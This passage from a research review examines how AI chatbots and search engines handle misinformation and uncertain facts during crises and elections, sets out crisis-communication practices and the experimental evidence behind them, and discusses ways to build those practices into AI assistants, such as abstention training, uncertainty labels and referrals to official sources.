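The citations depended heavily on the question. Five questions closely matched obscure Pravda stories, for example about biological laboratories in Armenia, and accounted for 20 citations. Five of NewsGuard's very specific questions accounted for the other 14. The three questions about well-known claims that major news outlets had debunked produced none. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because nothing better was available, not because Russia had manipulated them.

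The pattern fits data voids, but the questions about obscure stories also shared names and details with the Pravda articles. A search engine might have returned those articles because the words matched, even if better sources existed. In the voids Guerra and colleagues constructed, planted content appeared somewhat more often when a question used the false story's words, which raises the same possibility.

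The void explanation also accounts for the citations better than it accounts for the false answers. Nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot, but about 14 of the 21 false answers came from Gemini, which rarely or never cited Pravda. Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers in each country. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the chatbots invented these answers, because several failed on the same questions and none made up a web address, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule out invention.

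### Chatbots compared with search engines

An assistant's error rate is more informative when compared with that of a search engine. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published by NPR in August 2026, makes this comparison. In mid-July, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and four search engines. The questions covered 15 false narratives that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025, with one neutral and one leading question about each.

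The chatbots debunked the false narrative about three quarters of the time. After Russian shelling damaged a historic monastery, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. All six chatbots rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed it. This contrasts with the steep drop in Suzgun and colleagues' test, but famous propaganda that journalists have already refuted is much easier to recognize than a percentage credited to the wrong organization. In the first hours of a crisis, most false premises are likely to resemble the misattributed percentage.

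NPR compared chatbots and search engines only on complete failures. A chatbot failed completely if its answer never challenged the false narrative, and a search engine did if every relevant result on its first page repeated the narrative uncritically. Chatbots failed less often by this standard, even though a search engine needed only one good link to pass. The AI summaries at the top of search pages failed more often than the links. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative, and that many failed answers still contained useful context.

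The standard is also lenient toward chatbots, because even a late caveat keeps an answer from counting as a complete failure. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, but it came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI mentioned in its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. NPR did not count such mixed answers as debunks.

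### Whether a shortage of information is to blame

The most direct claim about scarcity comes from a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich. According to NPR, Wack found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are sparse. NPR's article includes no figures or description of the method, so the strength of the finding is hard to judge. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once they are in the training data. Full Fact's second round of questions suggests that an article can help much sooner, through search.

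But assistants also make mistakes about facts that are easy to find. In autumn 2026, a nonprofit commissioned an audit of seven AI products before the US midterm elections. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the audit covered 151,872 answers. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance about a deadline. These percentages come from NPR's reporting, as summarized in *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

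Election offices publish voting deadlines, so a shortage of reliable sources can explain few of these errors. Error rates varied more by product than by question. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. However, Claude had the lowest rate of false claims in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, at 10%, according to Euronews (2025). The models had changed in the meantime, and the tasks also differ. A chatbot that is good at recognizing propaganda can still fail to notice that a page about deadlines is out of date.

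Time is the hardest factor to separate from scarcity of information. As a crisis goes on, reliable reports accumulate, but people also correct rumors, users stop asking leading questions, and companies fix embarrassing answers. Google's false statement about the Kirk shooting disappeared overnight, and Microsoft stopped producing AI summaries for the failed questions NPR had sent it. An answer that improves after a day may therefore reflect new evidence or a company's intervention. The effect of an event's importance can't be isolated either, because reporters examined assistants during attacks that mattered to nearly everyone, and nobody ran the same check on a minor event that was equally uncertain.

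A better study would start asking neutral questions within an hour of an event, repeat each one several times an hour, and save the pages the assistant retrieved. The saved pages would help most in distinguishing claims the assistant invented from those it repeated. One Grok reply attributed the video of Kirk's shooting to "a sarcasm account". Without a record of the pages Grok retrieved, nobody outside the company can tell whether it invented this claim or found it in somebody's post.

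## Crisis communication practices and their results with people

Crisis communicators can supply missing information sooner, keep agencies from contradicting one another and give people reasons to trust what they hear, even though they cannot make a flood matter less to the people in its path. Two widely used manuals explain how to do these three things, but experiments have tested only some of their advice.

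### What the manuals advise

*Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication* (CERC, 2018), a manual from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), is for anyone who speaks for an organization during a public health emergency. It has six principles: be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect. Being first matters because people often continue to prefer the source they heard first. Being right includes saying what is unknown and what the organization is doing to find out. Promoting action means giving people something useful to do, which calms anxiety and restores some sense of control.

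Communicators do much of the work before the emergency, when they draft and test messages, train spokespeople and decide who must approve a statement. The manual also lists five pitfalls: mixed messages from several experts, late information, paternalism, failure to counter rumors as they arise, and public power struggles.

The World Health Organization gave similar advice in *Communicating risk in public health emergencies* (2017), which it developed through a more formal process. A panel of experts framed 12 questions, commissioned evidence reviews and agreed on recommendations. The panel advised authorities to tell the public explicitly what is and isn't known at the time. It also recommended that messages come early, agree across sources, avoid technical terms and suggest actions people can realistically take. The panel warned that when messages come late, rumors can become established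 beliefs.

The panel rated all of these recommendations as strong, meaning that they apply everywhere, and rated the evidence for them as moderate. But the strength of a recommendation also reflected feasibility, fairness and reported experience, and the panel strongly recommended a dedicated communication budget despite rating the evidence for it as very low. The reviews dealt largely with trust and protective behavior, which a message can improve without changing how many false claims people believe.

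### A first statement

Suppose a crew finds a leak in the dam from the earlier examples. Following the manuals, the county's first statement might read:

> At 5:40 this morning, a maintenance crew found water leaking from the base of the dam. The dam was standing when the crew checked it again at 6:15. We do not yet know what is causing the leak or whether it will get worse. Two engineers are inspecting the wall, and we are lowering the reservoir. We know this is frightening if you live below the dam. If you live on River Road or Mill Lane, please go to the high school now. It is open and has room for you. We are not asking anyone else to leave right now. Our next update will be at 7:30, on this station and on the county website, even if we have nothing new.

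The statement gives the known facts with the time of each observation, so a listener who hears it at 7:00 can tell how old the information is. It also answers a likely rumor, that the dam has burst, without repeating it. "We are not asking anyone else to leave" reports a decision, whereas "Everyone else is safe" would be a claim about the dam that the engineers could disprove within the hour.

The CDC advises organizations to explain how they will provide updates. Setting a fixed time for the next update adds a little to this advice, because people can check whether the county updates them when it said it would. If the engineers are still working at 7:30, the county can say so, report whether the leak has grown, and say when the next update will come. In the university lockdown described earlier, students who heard nothing could not tell whether there was no news or nobody was sharing it.

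### What admitting uncertainty does to trust

Officials often fear that people will trust them less if they admit doubt. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this with 4,249 people. In the first, participants read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

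The table shows the combined results of the four experiments, compared with giving the estimate alone. The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Added to the estimate | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
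| A sentence in words | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.55 means that about 65% of the time, a random person who saw only the estimate would trust the number more than a random person who read the sentence. For the range, the figure is 54%, close to the 50% expected if the range made no difference. Some loss of trust in the number is reasonable because it is uncertain. Trust in the source matters more to an official who has to speak to the public again, and the range barely affected it.

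The researchers then ran an experiment on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Readers noticed when the article gave a range, but they trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist about as much as readers whose article gave no range.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. All read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies need hospital care. On a seven-point scale, adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points and had no significant effect on trust in the source. Adding a vague sentence instead lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in the source by 0.12 points.

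Reviews of the wider research also find small effects. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Twenty-three of the studies found no effect either way. But only seven of the 28 had no major flaws in their methods, and most used fictitious situations without a real communicator.

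An average close to zero can also hide opposite reactions. In older studies reviewed in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25% and 49% of participants saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Prior beliefs may explain some of this, though the evidence conflicts. Van der Bles and colleagues found that people's views on immigration did not change how they reacted to uncertainty about migration figures. But Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* that the reaction depends on whether the evidence fits what people already believe.

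These trials mostly tested an easier case than the dam, because early in a flood officials may have no range to give. "We do not yet know what is causing the leak" resembles the sentences that did worse, but those were deliberately vague, while the county's statement says exactly what is unknown and who is trying to find out. That detail may help, though explanations don't always. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* found that people trusted information less when a label described the evidence as low in quality or of uncertain quality, and that giving a reason for the label made no difference.

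Admitting uncertainty can also make people less willing to act. In Norwegian and US trials reported in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, people were less likely to say they would wear glasses to protect against COVID-19 when they were told how uncertain the benefit was. That reluctance is sensible when the evidence is weak, but it could be fatal if a dam is leaking. In its statement, the county therefore admits doubt about the leak but not about what people on River Road should do. A Canadian study, *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025), offers modest support for this approach. Participants who read about a possible microbe in tap water, on which experts disagreed, trusted the government marginally more when it called the microbe a potential risk and recommended precautions.

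### When the first statement turns out to be wrong

"Be first" and "be right" can conflict, because the fastest statement relies on the least evidence. The manuals advise speaking early but claiming only what the evidence supports. In November 2020, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues tested the value of that restraint (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). They asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. In one version, the representative said the vaccine was 60% effective. In the other, the representative said it was between 50% and 70% effective and explained why no one could be more precise. Everyone then read that, according to the most reliable research, the figure was nearer 40%.

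The two groups trusted the representative equally at first. After the new research, trust fell in both groups, but further in the group that heard the confident version (d = 0.34). Willingness to be vaccinated showed the same pattern, with the same effect size. The cautious version helped even though its range was also wrong. However, the versions differed in more than the range, since the confident one promised that restrictions would end and the cautious one said only that they might. The experiment also compressed a week into a few minutes. *When evidence changes*, an 800-person experiment by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, similarly concluded that admitting uncertainty protects trust when a health authority's finding is later overturned.

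Speaking early is therefore less risky if officials say they expect to revise the statement. Officials who wait for certainty leave people to come up with their own explanations, but they lose more trust later if they claim certainty too soon. Leaving out bad news carries a similar risk. WHO cites reports that when Ebola spread within the United States, officials added to the panic by not mentioning breaches of infection control in their early communication.

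Experts who contradict each other may do more harm than one source that changes its mind. Gretton and Mastroianni describe a study in which conflicting messages about red meat and cancer lowered trust in scientists. Trust fell more when researchers or their findings disagreed than when one source changed its guidance. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) combined 43 articles in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* and found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (d = 0.09), while disagreement among experts had a small negative effect (d = −0.12). An earlier review, *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication*, found no study in which such disagreement had helped.

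This supports the manuals' advice that agencies coordinate their messages, as long as they really agree. If the county's engineers and the state's disagree about the leak, a joint statement that hides the dispute will look dishonest when the dispute becomes public. Even real agreement can backfire. In another study Gretton and Mastroianni cite, greater agreement among experts reduced support for a policy among people who distrusted scientists, possibly because it looked like collusion.

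### Denying a rumor

Bordia, DiFonzo and Schulz (2000), in *Source characteristics in denying rumors of organizational closure*, varied who denied a rumor that an organization would close. The denial reduced anxiety and belief in the rumor more when people saw its source as honest. The source's knowledge and status had no overall effect of their own. This suggests that the county should choose a spokesperson whom people consider honest over one with higher status. But the experiment concerned perceived honesty, so a false denial might work just as well if the official giving it seems honest.

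People may also remember the rumor and forget the denial. The Institute for Public Relations summarizes a 2005 study by Skurnik and colleagues in which people, especially older adults, were told that claims were false but later remembered them as true. Attempts to reproduce this effect have had mixed results. The Institute recommends stating the accurate message without repeating the false one. But a denial that never mentions the rumor can fail because people may not realize it applies to what they heard. The Australian police had to mention search warrants in Lakemba to deny that they were carrying any out.

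The effect of a denial therefore depends on how many people have already heard the rumor. As an invented example, suppose a denial reaches all 10,000 residents of a town, and 60% of those who have heard the rumor believe it. The denial cuts that share to 30%, but 2% of the people who learn of the rumor only from the denial later remember it as true.

| Residents who had heard the rumor | Believers the denial removes | Believers the denial adds | Net change in believers |
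|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 150 | 190 | +40 |
| 4,000 | 1,200 | 120 | −1,080 |

With these numbers, the denial does more good than harm once about 6% of the town has heard the rumor. Officials rarely know the real figures, but the example shows why they should not answer every rumor. Spiro and Starbird likewise argue in Issues in Science and Technology that drawing attention to a rumor that is likely to die out may not be worthwhile, but that correcting a harmful one early is valuable if it could spread widely.

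Officials can also respond before they know whether a claim is true. In the talk slides *Returning to Rumoring*, Starbird recommends the word "rumor" because it doesn't commit officials to calling the claim false. Using it also lets them treat the people spreading the claim as possible sources of information. If residents say a second leak has appeared, the county can ask who saw it and send someone to look. A denial issued without checking could be wrong and would discourage the next witness.

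Many experiments outside emergencies have found that corrections reduce belief in false claims without eliminating it. Some people likewise went on believing the Texas rescue story after it was retracted. But participants in an experiment have to read the correction, whereas frightened people in a flood may never see it. WHO's reviewers concluded that social media users check the vast majority of messages themselves. The Boston and Sydney rumors described earlier give less reason for optimism, because denials usually came after the first speculation and were sometimes very rare.

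### Warning people in advance

Communicators can warn people about a rumor before they hear it, which is sometimes called prebunking. This avoids having to find them afterward. Communicators must predict the false claim, which is hard for a particular event but easier for a type of event. Spiro and Starbird give the example of the 2023 train derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, which released toxic chemicals. Communicators there could have studied public discussion of earlier oil spills and chemical accidents to see which rumors were likely.

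In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) report two British experiments comparing traditional persuasive messages with balanced ones. The balanced messages warned of misperceptions in advance, gave both risks and benefits, admitted uncertainty and described the quality of the evidence. They did not undermine trust, but because the experiments changed all of these features together, they cannot show what the warnings contributed.

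Other trials tested warning people that official advice would change. Gretton and Mastroianni describe an experiment in which reminders of changing COVID-19 guidance made experts seem less credible. The effect was smaller when people had first read that such changes are expected and are a sign of scientific progress. The timing of this explanation may matter. In a study in Spain, people trusted the ministry less when an official announced an uncertain flu risk than when the message sounded certain, even though the uncertain message also explained that nobody has perfect knowledge of health risks.

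The county could use this finding at no cost by saying in its first statement that the evacuation area may grow or shrink as the engineers learn more. This would prepare people for a revision, but it would not teach them to recognize a false claim. Most trials of prebunking have covered topics such as vaccines and elections, where the false claims are familiar and there is time to prepare.

### When people distrust officials

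All of these practices work only if people listen, and whether they do may depend on how authorities have behaved in the past. *Informed decisions about public health and social measures* (2025) argues that authorities did not always explain candidly why their COVID-19 advice changed, so people sometimes found the advice untruthful and inconsistent. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more skeptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of this group felt that key information had been missing. The survey relied on people's own explanations of their distrust, so it cannot show that clearer messages would have prevented it.

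WHO recommends working through people whom the community already trusts and involving them in decisions. These people are not always the obvious leaders. During the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014–2015, people distrusted some leaders and some of the workers paid to respond, and organizations turned to volunteers. A review of reports on emergencies found 31 documents that described engaging local leaders, but no formal assessment of whether it worked.

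An official source can also be wrong, as Hawaii's false missile alert showed. If people trusted officials completely, they would believe such an error as readily as a true warning. Communicators should make statements easy to check, for instance by giving times, naming who saw what and publishing photographs of the dam. This also helps skeptical residents, because they can believe the evidence without trusting the county.

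### Rumor clinics, telephone lines and web pages

Some organizations have set up permanent services to answer rumors. During the Second World War, American newspapers such as the *Boston Herald* ran rumor clinics, columns that printed and refuted rumors. In the late 1960s, Chicago and other American cities opened rumor control centers, which people could call to ask whether a story about a riot was true. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency now publishes web pages that list and answer rumors about a disaster.

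Letters, calls and page views show that people want such a service, but they don't measure whether it changes what people believe. During the Ebola outbreak, for example, a WhatsApp service run with the BBC sent health messages to about 20,000 subscribers, but that number measures only the messages' reach. Even a survey that found fewer false beliefs among a clinic's readers would be hard to interpret, because people who read refutations every week may have been more skeptical to begin with.

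The polls of students before and after Roosevelt's Pearl Harbor broadcast, described earlier, come closer to measuring the effect of a wartime denial. But the students who followed the speech may already have been more willing to believe the president, so the denial may have reduced doubt by less than the polls suggest.

A telephone line is also the wrong remedy if people need more than a factual answer. Knopf concluded that racial conflict itself produced much of the ambiguity during the riots of the 1960s. If so, callers could get an accurate answer and still keep the hostility that had made the rumor plausible. A city could test a line or a web page by announcing it first in randomly chosen neighborhoods, then surveying people in all neighborhoods about the same true and false claims.

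### The practices ranked by evidence

This ranking is based on how well studies have tested each practice with people in conditions like those of an official crisis statement. Corrections and prebunking would rank higher if it also included the many experiments on politics and everyday health claims.

| Rank | Practice | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give a range with an uncertain number | Large randomized experiments in several countries and one on a live news site | Shows little harm to trust, not fewer rumors |
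| 2 | Keep messages from different sources consistent | Experiments and reviews on disagreement among experts | Small effects, mostly outside emergencies |
| 3 | Admit early that the evidence may change | Randomized experiments with later contradictory evidence | Imaginary announcements |
| 4 | Have a source that people consider honest deny the rumor | An experiment that measured belief and anxiety | A rumor about an organization closing, not a disaster |
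| 5 | Warn people in advance | Experiments on changing advice and on balanced messages | Little on false claims about a new event |
| 6 | Speak early and update on a schedule | Field studies and expert judgment | Silence often coincides with fear and confusion |
| 7 | Run a clinic, telephone line or rumor page | Case reports | Use of the service says little about belief |

Denial would move to the top of the order if the only measure were whether people believe fewer false claims, because the experiments behind the first three practices measured mainly trust and willingness to act. Early, regular updates rank low because they are hard to test, not because studies have found them ineffective. Researchers could vary the timing of updates in an emergency drill and count the false claims that participants pass on.

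## The same practices applied to assistants

Developers can build most of this advice into an assistant through its training, its standing instructions, its search tool or the page that displays its answers. Results with people don't show whether the advice works in assistants, because an assistant may give fewer false answers for reasons unrelated to trust or fear. In this section, a practice is "directly tested" if researchers have compared a model's errors with and without it, and "partly tested" if they have measured only something related, such as how users rate an answer or how often an assistant mentions an official website.

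### Saying what is not known

A model can learn to abstain during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a program scores the model's answers and adjusts it toward those that score well. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and r points for "I don't know". Like the error penalties described earlier, these points set a confidence threshold for answering, equal to (1 + r)/2, which is 65% when r is 0.3 and 37.5% when r is −0.25.

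They trained two small open models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The table shows the results for the larger one, Qwen-3-4B.

| Version of the model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no option to abstain | 67.5% | 32.5% | – |
| Untrained, with the option | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| Trained with r = −0.25 | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| Trained with r = 0 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
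| Trained with r = 0.3 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

Compared with the first row, the highest reward removed about 22 wrong answers and about 20 right ones per 100 questions. The abstentions were not random, since a model that declined 41% of the questions at random would have got about 40% right and 19% wrong.

The right reward for abstaining, r, depends on the model. Granite-3.3-2B, the smaller model, answered every question when r was −0.5 and none when r was 0.3. Both results follow from the scoring, which gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. A random guess among four options scores 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 points on average, so abstaining for −0.5 is never better than guessing. Granite got fewer than half the questions right, so it could score more by always abstaining for 0.3 points than by answering everything.

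The method had more trouble with open-ended mathematics problems, which, like most questions in a crisis, don't come with four options. Granite almost never abstained on them before training, so the program had almost no abstentions to reward. Jha and colleagues got around this by first training the model on examples in which "I don't know" replaced 30% of the answers, chosen at random. Wrong answers then fell from 54% to 26%, and correct answers from 46% to 35%. All of these figures are rough because the test sets had only about 100 questions.

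An instruction to abstain is much cheaper than retraining. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested one alone and together with an automatic check on the answer. The check uses three scores from 0 to 1. A is the agreement among three answers to the same question, P is how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded, and C is the share of the answer's main words that also appear in the supplied documents. The system withholds the answer if

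1 − (A + P + C)/3 > 0.55

Each model received 50 questions. The documents contained the answers to ten of them. For the other 40, the documents lacked the answer or contradicted each other, so the model was supposed to abstain. The table shows how often each model answered when it should have abstained or, in one case, got an answerable question wrong.

| Model | Neither measure | Instruction | Check | Both |
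|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

The instruction accounted for nearly all of the effect. Adding the check changed the outcome of only one question, for the weakest model. However, the instruction also led GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to each decline one of the ten questions they could have answered. Hintsanen reports this as 10%, but the true rate could be quite different with so few questions.

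The check did worst with contradictory documents, where it would be most needed in a crisis. It let through 7 of 10 such answers from each of the two GPT-4o models. The models picked one document and stuck to it, so their answers were consistent and matched a source. Even the lowest value Hintsanen reports for each of the three scores on these answers (0.67, 0.46 and 0.26) would have given a result of 0.54, just under the limit. During the Bondi attack, an assistant that relied on this check could have repeated the Crabtree story every time and passed.

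A second test used 100 questions with no documents. The instruction made both GPT-4o models abstain every time, but GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62 questions. The check raised that number to 100. Hintsanen counted every answer as a hallucination, even if it was correct, so this test measures whether the models followed the instruction more than whether their answers were true.

Saying what is not known is the best-tested of these practices for models. It has been tested directly, but only on small or old models answering quiz questions. Stating a penalty for errors also made newer models abstain more, as described earlier, but they still abstained too little.

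### How users react to doubt

Abstention can also leave users less satisfied. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 American adults 18 questions with prepared answers, some true and some false. In four of the five groups, the system refused to answer two or four of the questions. Participants recognized that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones, but they were still more satisfied with a false answer than with a refusal.

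When the system refused only twice, participants were more satisfied if it gave a reason. They rated their satisfaction with a bare refusal at 1.23 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.91 when the system added that it had found too little information or conflicting information. When the system refused four times, the same explanations made no significant difference. Participants also considered its other answers no more accurate than answers from a system that never refused.

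Developers who train a model on users' ratings may therefore unintentionally reward it for making up an answer instead of declining to give one. But the participants were judging answers to general-knowledge questions and had nothing at stake. Someone deciding whether to drive across a bridge might value an honest refusal more than they did.

Hedged answers are a poorer compromise than they seem because models' own hedges are a weak guide to accuracy. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. These rates imply that about 444 of every 1,000 answers were wrong. A user who rejected every hedged answer would have avoided about 110 wrong answers, lost about 62 right ones, and still accepted about 330 wrong ones.

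The models did especially badly when a question left out what it was about, such as whether "the station" is open in a city with several. Of their answers to such questions, 52.0% were wrong. They began by stating their assumption or pointing out that something was missing in only 27 of 471 answers. An instruction to name the station before answering might reduce these errors, but the study did not test this.

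Developers can also add a label or a sentence about the answer's reliability. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some saw a confidence label or a percentage, some saw icons for the sources, and others saw icons with a sentence such as "Not many sources list these same instructions". The designs had small effects on trust, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Without that information, people could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, rating their accuracy at 3.78 and 3.63 out of 5, respectively.

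The comparison between designs combines each design's high-confidence and low-confidence versions, so it does not show how much a warning alone lowers trust. Interviews with eight users suggest that the effects were weak partly because people interpreted confidence percentages differently. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or as how closely the answer followed its source.

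Some displays of doubt may even discourage checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on decisions made with a model's help, reports that showing uncertainty for individual words made people agree with the AI more. Showing it for the relations within an answer made them click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they treated the display as a substitute for looking things up. Hedging has been only partly tested, because these experiments measured ratings and behavior in calm conditions and none involved breaking news.

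### Filling the gap quickly

Crisis communicators fill information gaps by speaking early. An assistant has to find what they said, so its developers must make it search when a question is about something recent. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of more than 600 questions about the US midterm elections, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 95%.

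Assistants can still give bad answers when they search. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six models with search enabled ordinary voters' questions about ten states (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). In English, 29% of the answers were incomplete, outdated or wrong. Sonnet 4.6 gave an accurate and complete answer 64% of the time, compared with 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A fifth of the answers from DeepSeek's model relied on information about past elections. An assistant that relies on old information during a flood could send people to a shelter from last year's plan.

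These figures probably overstate the problem nationwide, because the researchers picked states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies. In Spanish, 55% of answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English. A city that publishes emergency information in several languages therefore can't assume that assistants will serve all its residents equally well.

The BBC study can be treated as a direct test of fresh retrieval, because accuracy fell sharply without search. But retrieval also exposes assistants to unreliable pages, as in NewsGuard's audits.

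Officials control whether a reliable page exists. De la Fuente and colleagues advise election offices to keep their pages current and open to crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines and assistants. The same advice suits emergency agencies. If a county blocks crawlers from its flood page, an assistant may find the rumor about the dam but not the county's answer to it. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* proposes that search companies work with news organizations to fill data voids before anyone exploits them. For a crisis, that could mean preparing a page about a dam's condition before the dam leaks.

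Supplying reliable pages has been partly tested. Full Fact's repeated questioning of assistants suggests that a new article can correct their answers, but there was no comparison group. Publishing quickly also carries a risk, since an assistant can spread an official mistake just as quickly as an official correction.

### Directing people to one responsible source

Agencies coordinate so that people don't hear conflicting messages. Assistants can similarly send everyone with the same question to the office responsible for the answer. Companies have put most of their public effort into voting, where mistakes used to be very common. In January 2024, about 50 experts tested five models on voters' questions and rated half the answers inaccurate, according to the Las Vegas Sun.

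By 2026, the companies had taken different approaches. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes ChatGPT's built-in feed from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles voting rules with state and local officials. ChatGPT's answers also link to official sources. Claude writes its own answer and displays a banner next to it that points to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, notes that the sample banner warns that Claude's information may be outdated.

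States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) measured how often assistants sent voters to official sites before OpenAI added its feed. In early 2026, ChatGPT mentioned a state election website in 39.4% of its answers. The rate was 88.2% for questions about the nearest polling place, because without the user's address ChatGPT could do little except recommend the official lookup tool. The rate was 33.6% for the other questions, where it could write a plausible answer itself.

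Until about February 2, 55.6% of Google's AI summaries mentioned a state website. Google then began replacing many of the summaries with bare lists of links. The lists averaged 9.6 links, up from 3.7, but never recommended an official site or explained which link to trust. They contain no statements that could be confabulated, but users have to identify the responsible office themselves. When States United asked Google's AI why the format had changed, the answer cited accuracy and advertising revenue. That answer may be a confabulation too, since nothing shows that the model had access to the company's reasons.

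The share of ChatGPT's answers with factual errors fell from 8.2% in autumn 2025 to zero in the second round, and Google's fell from 6.9% to zero. Google's new format can't explain the whole improvement, because ChatGPT still wrote full answers. The second round also covered fewer states. Answers without errors could still be incomplete, and ChatGPT left candidates out of 88.9% of its lists for governor's races.

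In the October 2026 audit described earlier, ChatGPT, which had a built-in feed, made far fewer mistakes about voting than Claude, which had a banner. In one case, Bot Mutiny reports, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. The feed may have contributed little to the difference, because OpenAI's model was already far ahead of Anthropic's in June, before the feed began. A fair test would ask one assistant the same questions with the feed on and off.

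Directing people to one source has therefore been partly tested. Researchers have counted referrals, but these studies don't show whether users follow them or end up better informed. There appears to be no comparable count for floods or attacks, and choosing one source is harder in an emergency. A single office is legally responsible for a registration deadline, whereas after an attack the police know about suspects, hospitals know about the injured and the transit agency knows which stations are open. Relying on one source also means sharing its mistakes, as in Hawaii's false missile alert.

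### Warning that information is thin

Google Search has tried warning users about data voids with three banners, for results that may be unreliable, match the search poorly, or are changing quickly. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) took 1.4 million searches from social media posts that urged people to look something up, and ran them three times between October 2023 and September 2024.

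The banner about unreliable results appeared for 0.021% of the searches in the first round, 0.015% in the second and none in the third. Google had probably dropped it by then, since the results had barely improved. The banner had also been inconsistent. When Robertson and colleagues repeated the affected searches every few hours, an average of 3.2% of those with a banner had lost it by the next attempt, even when the results were very similar.

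To estimate how many voids Google had missed, the researchers trained a model to predict the banner from the search and its results. The model flagged 29 to 58 times as many searches as Google had. The banner about quickly changing results, the one most relevant to a crisis, appeared for no more than 10 searches in any round. The researchers did not time their searches to follow breaking events, so this low count is weak evidence of how the banner performs in emergencies.

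An assistant could use the same signal if its search tool reported finding few independent sources, or only very recent ones, and its instructions required a warning in the answer. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* proposes passing Google's banners on to chatbots and notes that little is known about whether this happens. Assistants already give such warnings sometimes, as they did in the data voids Guerra and colleagues studied.

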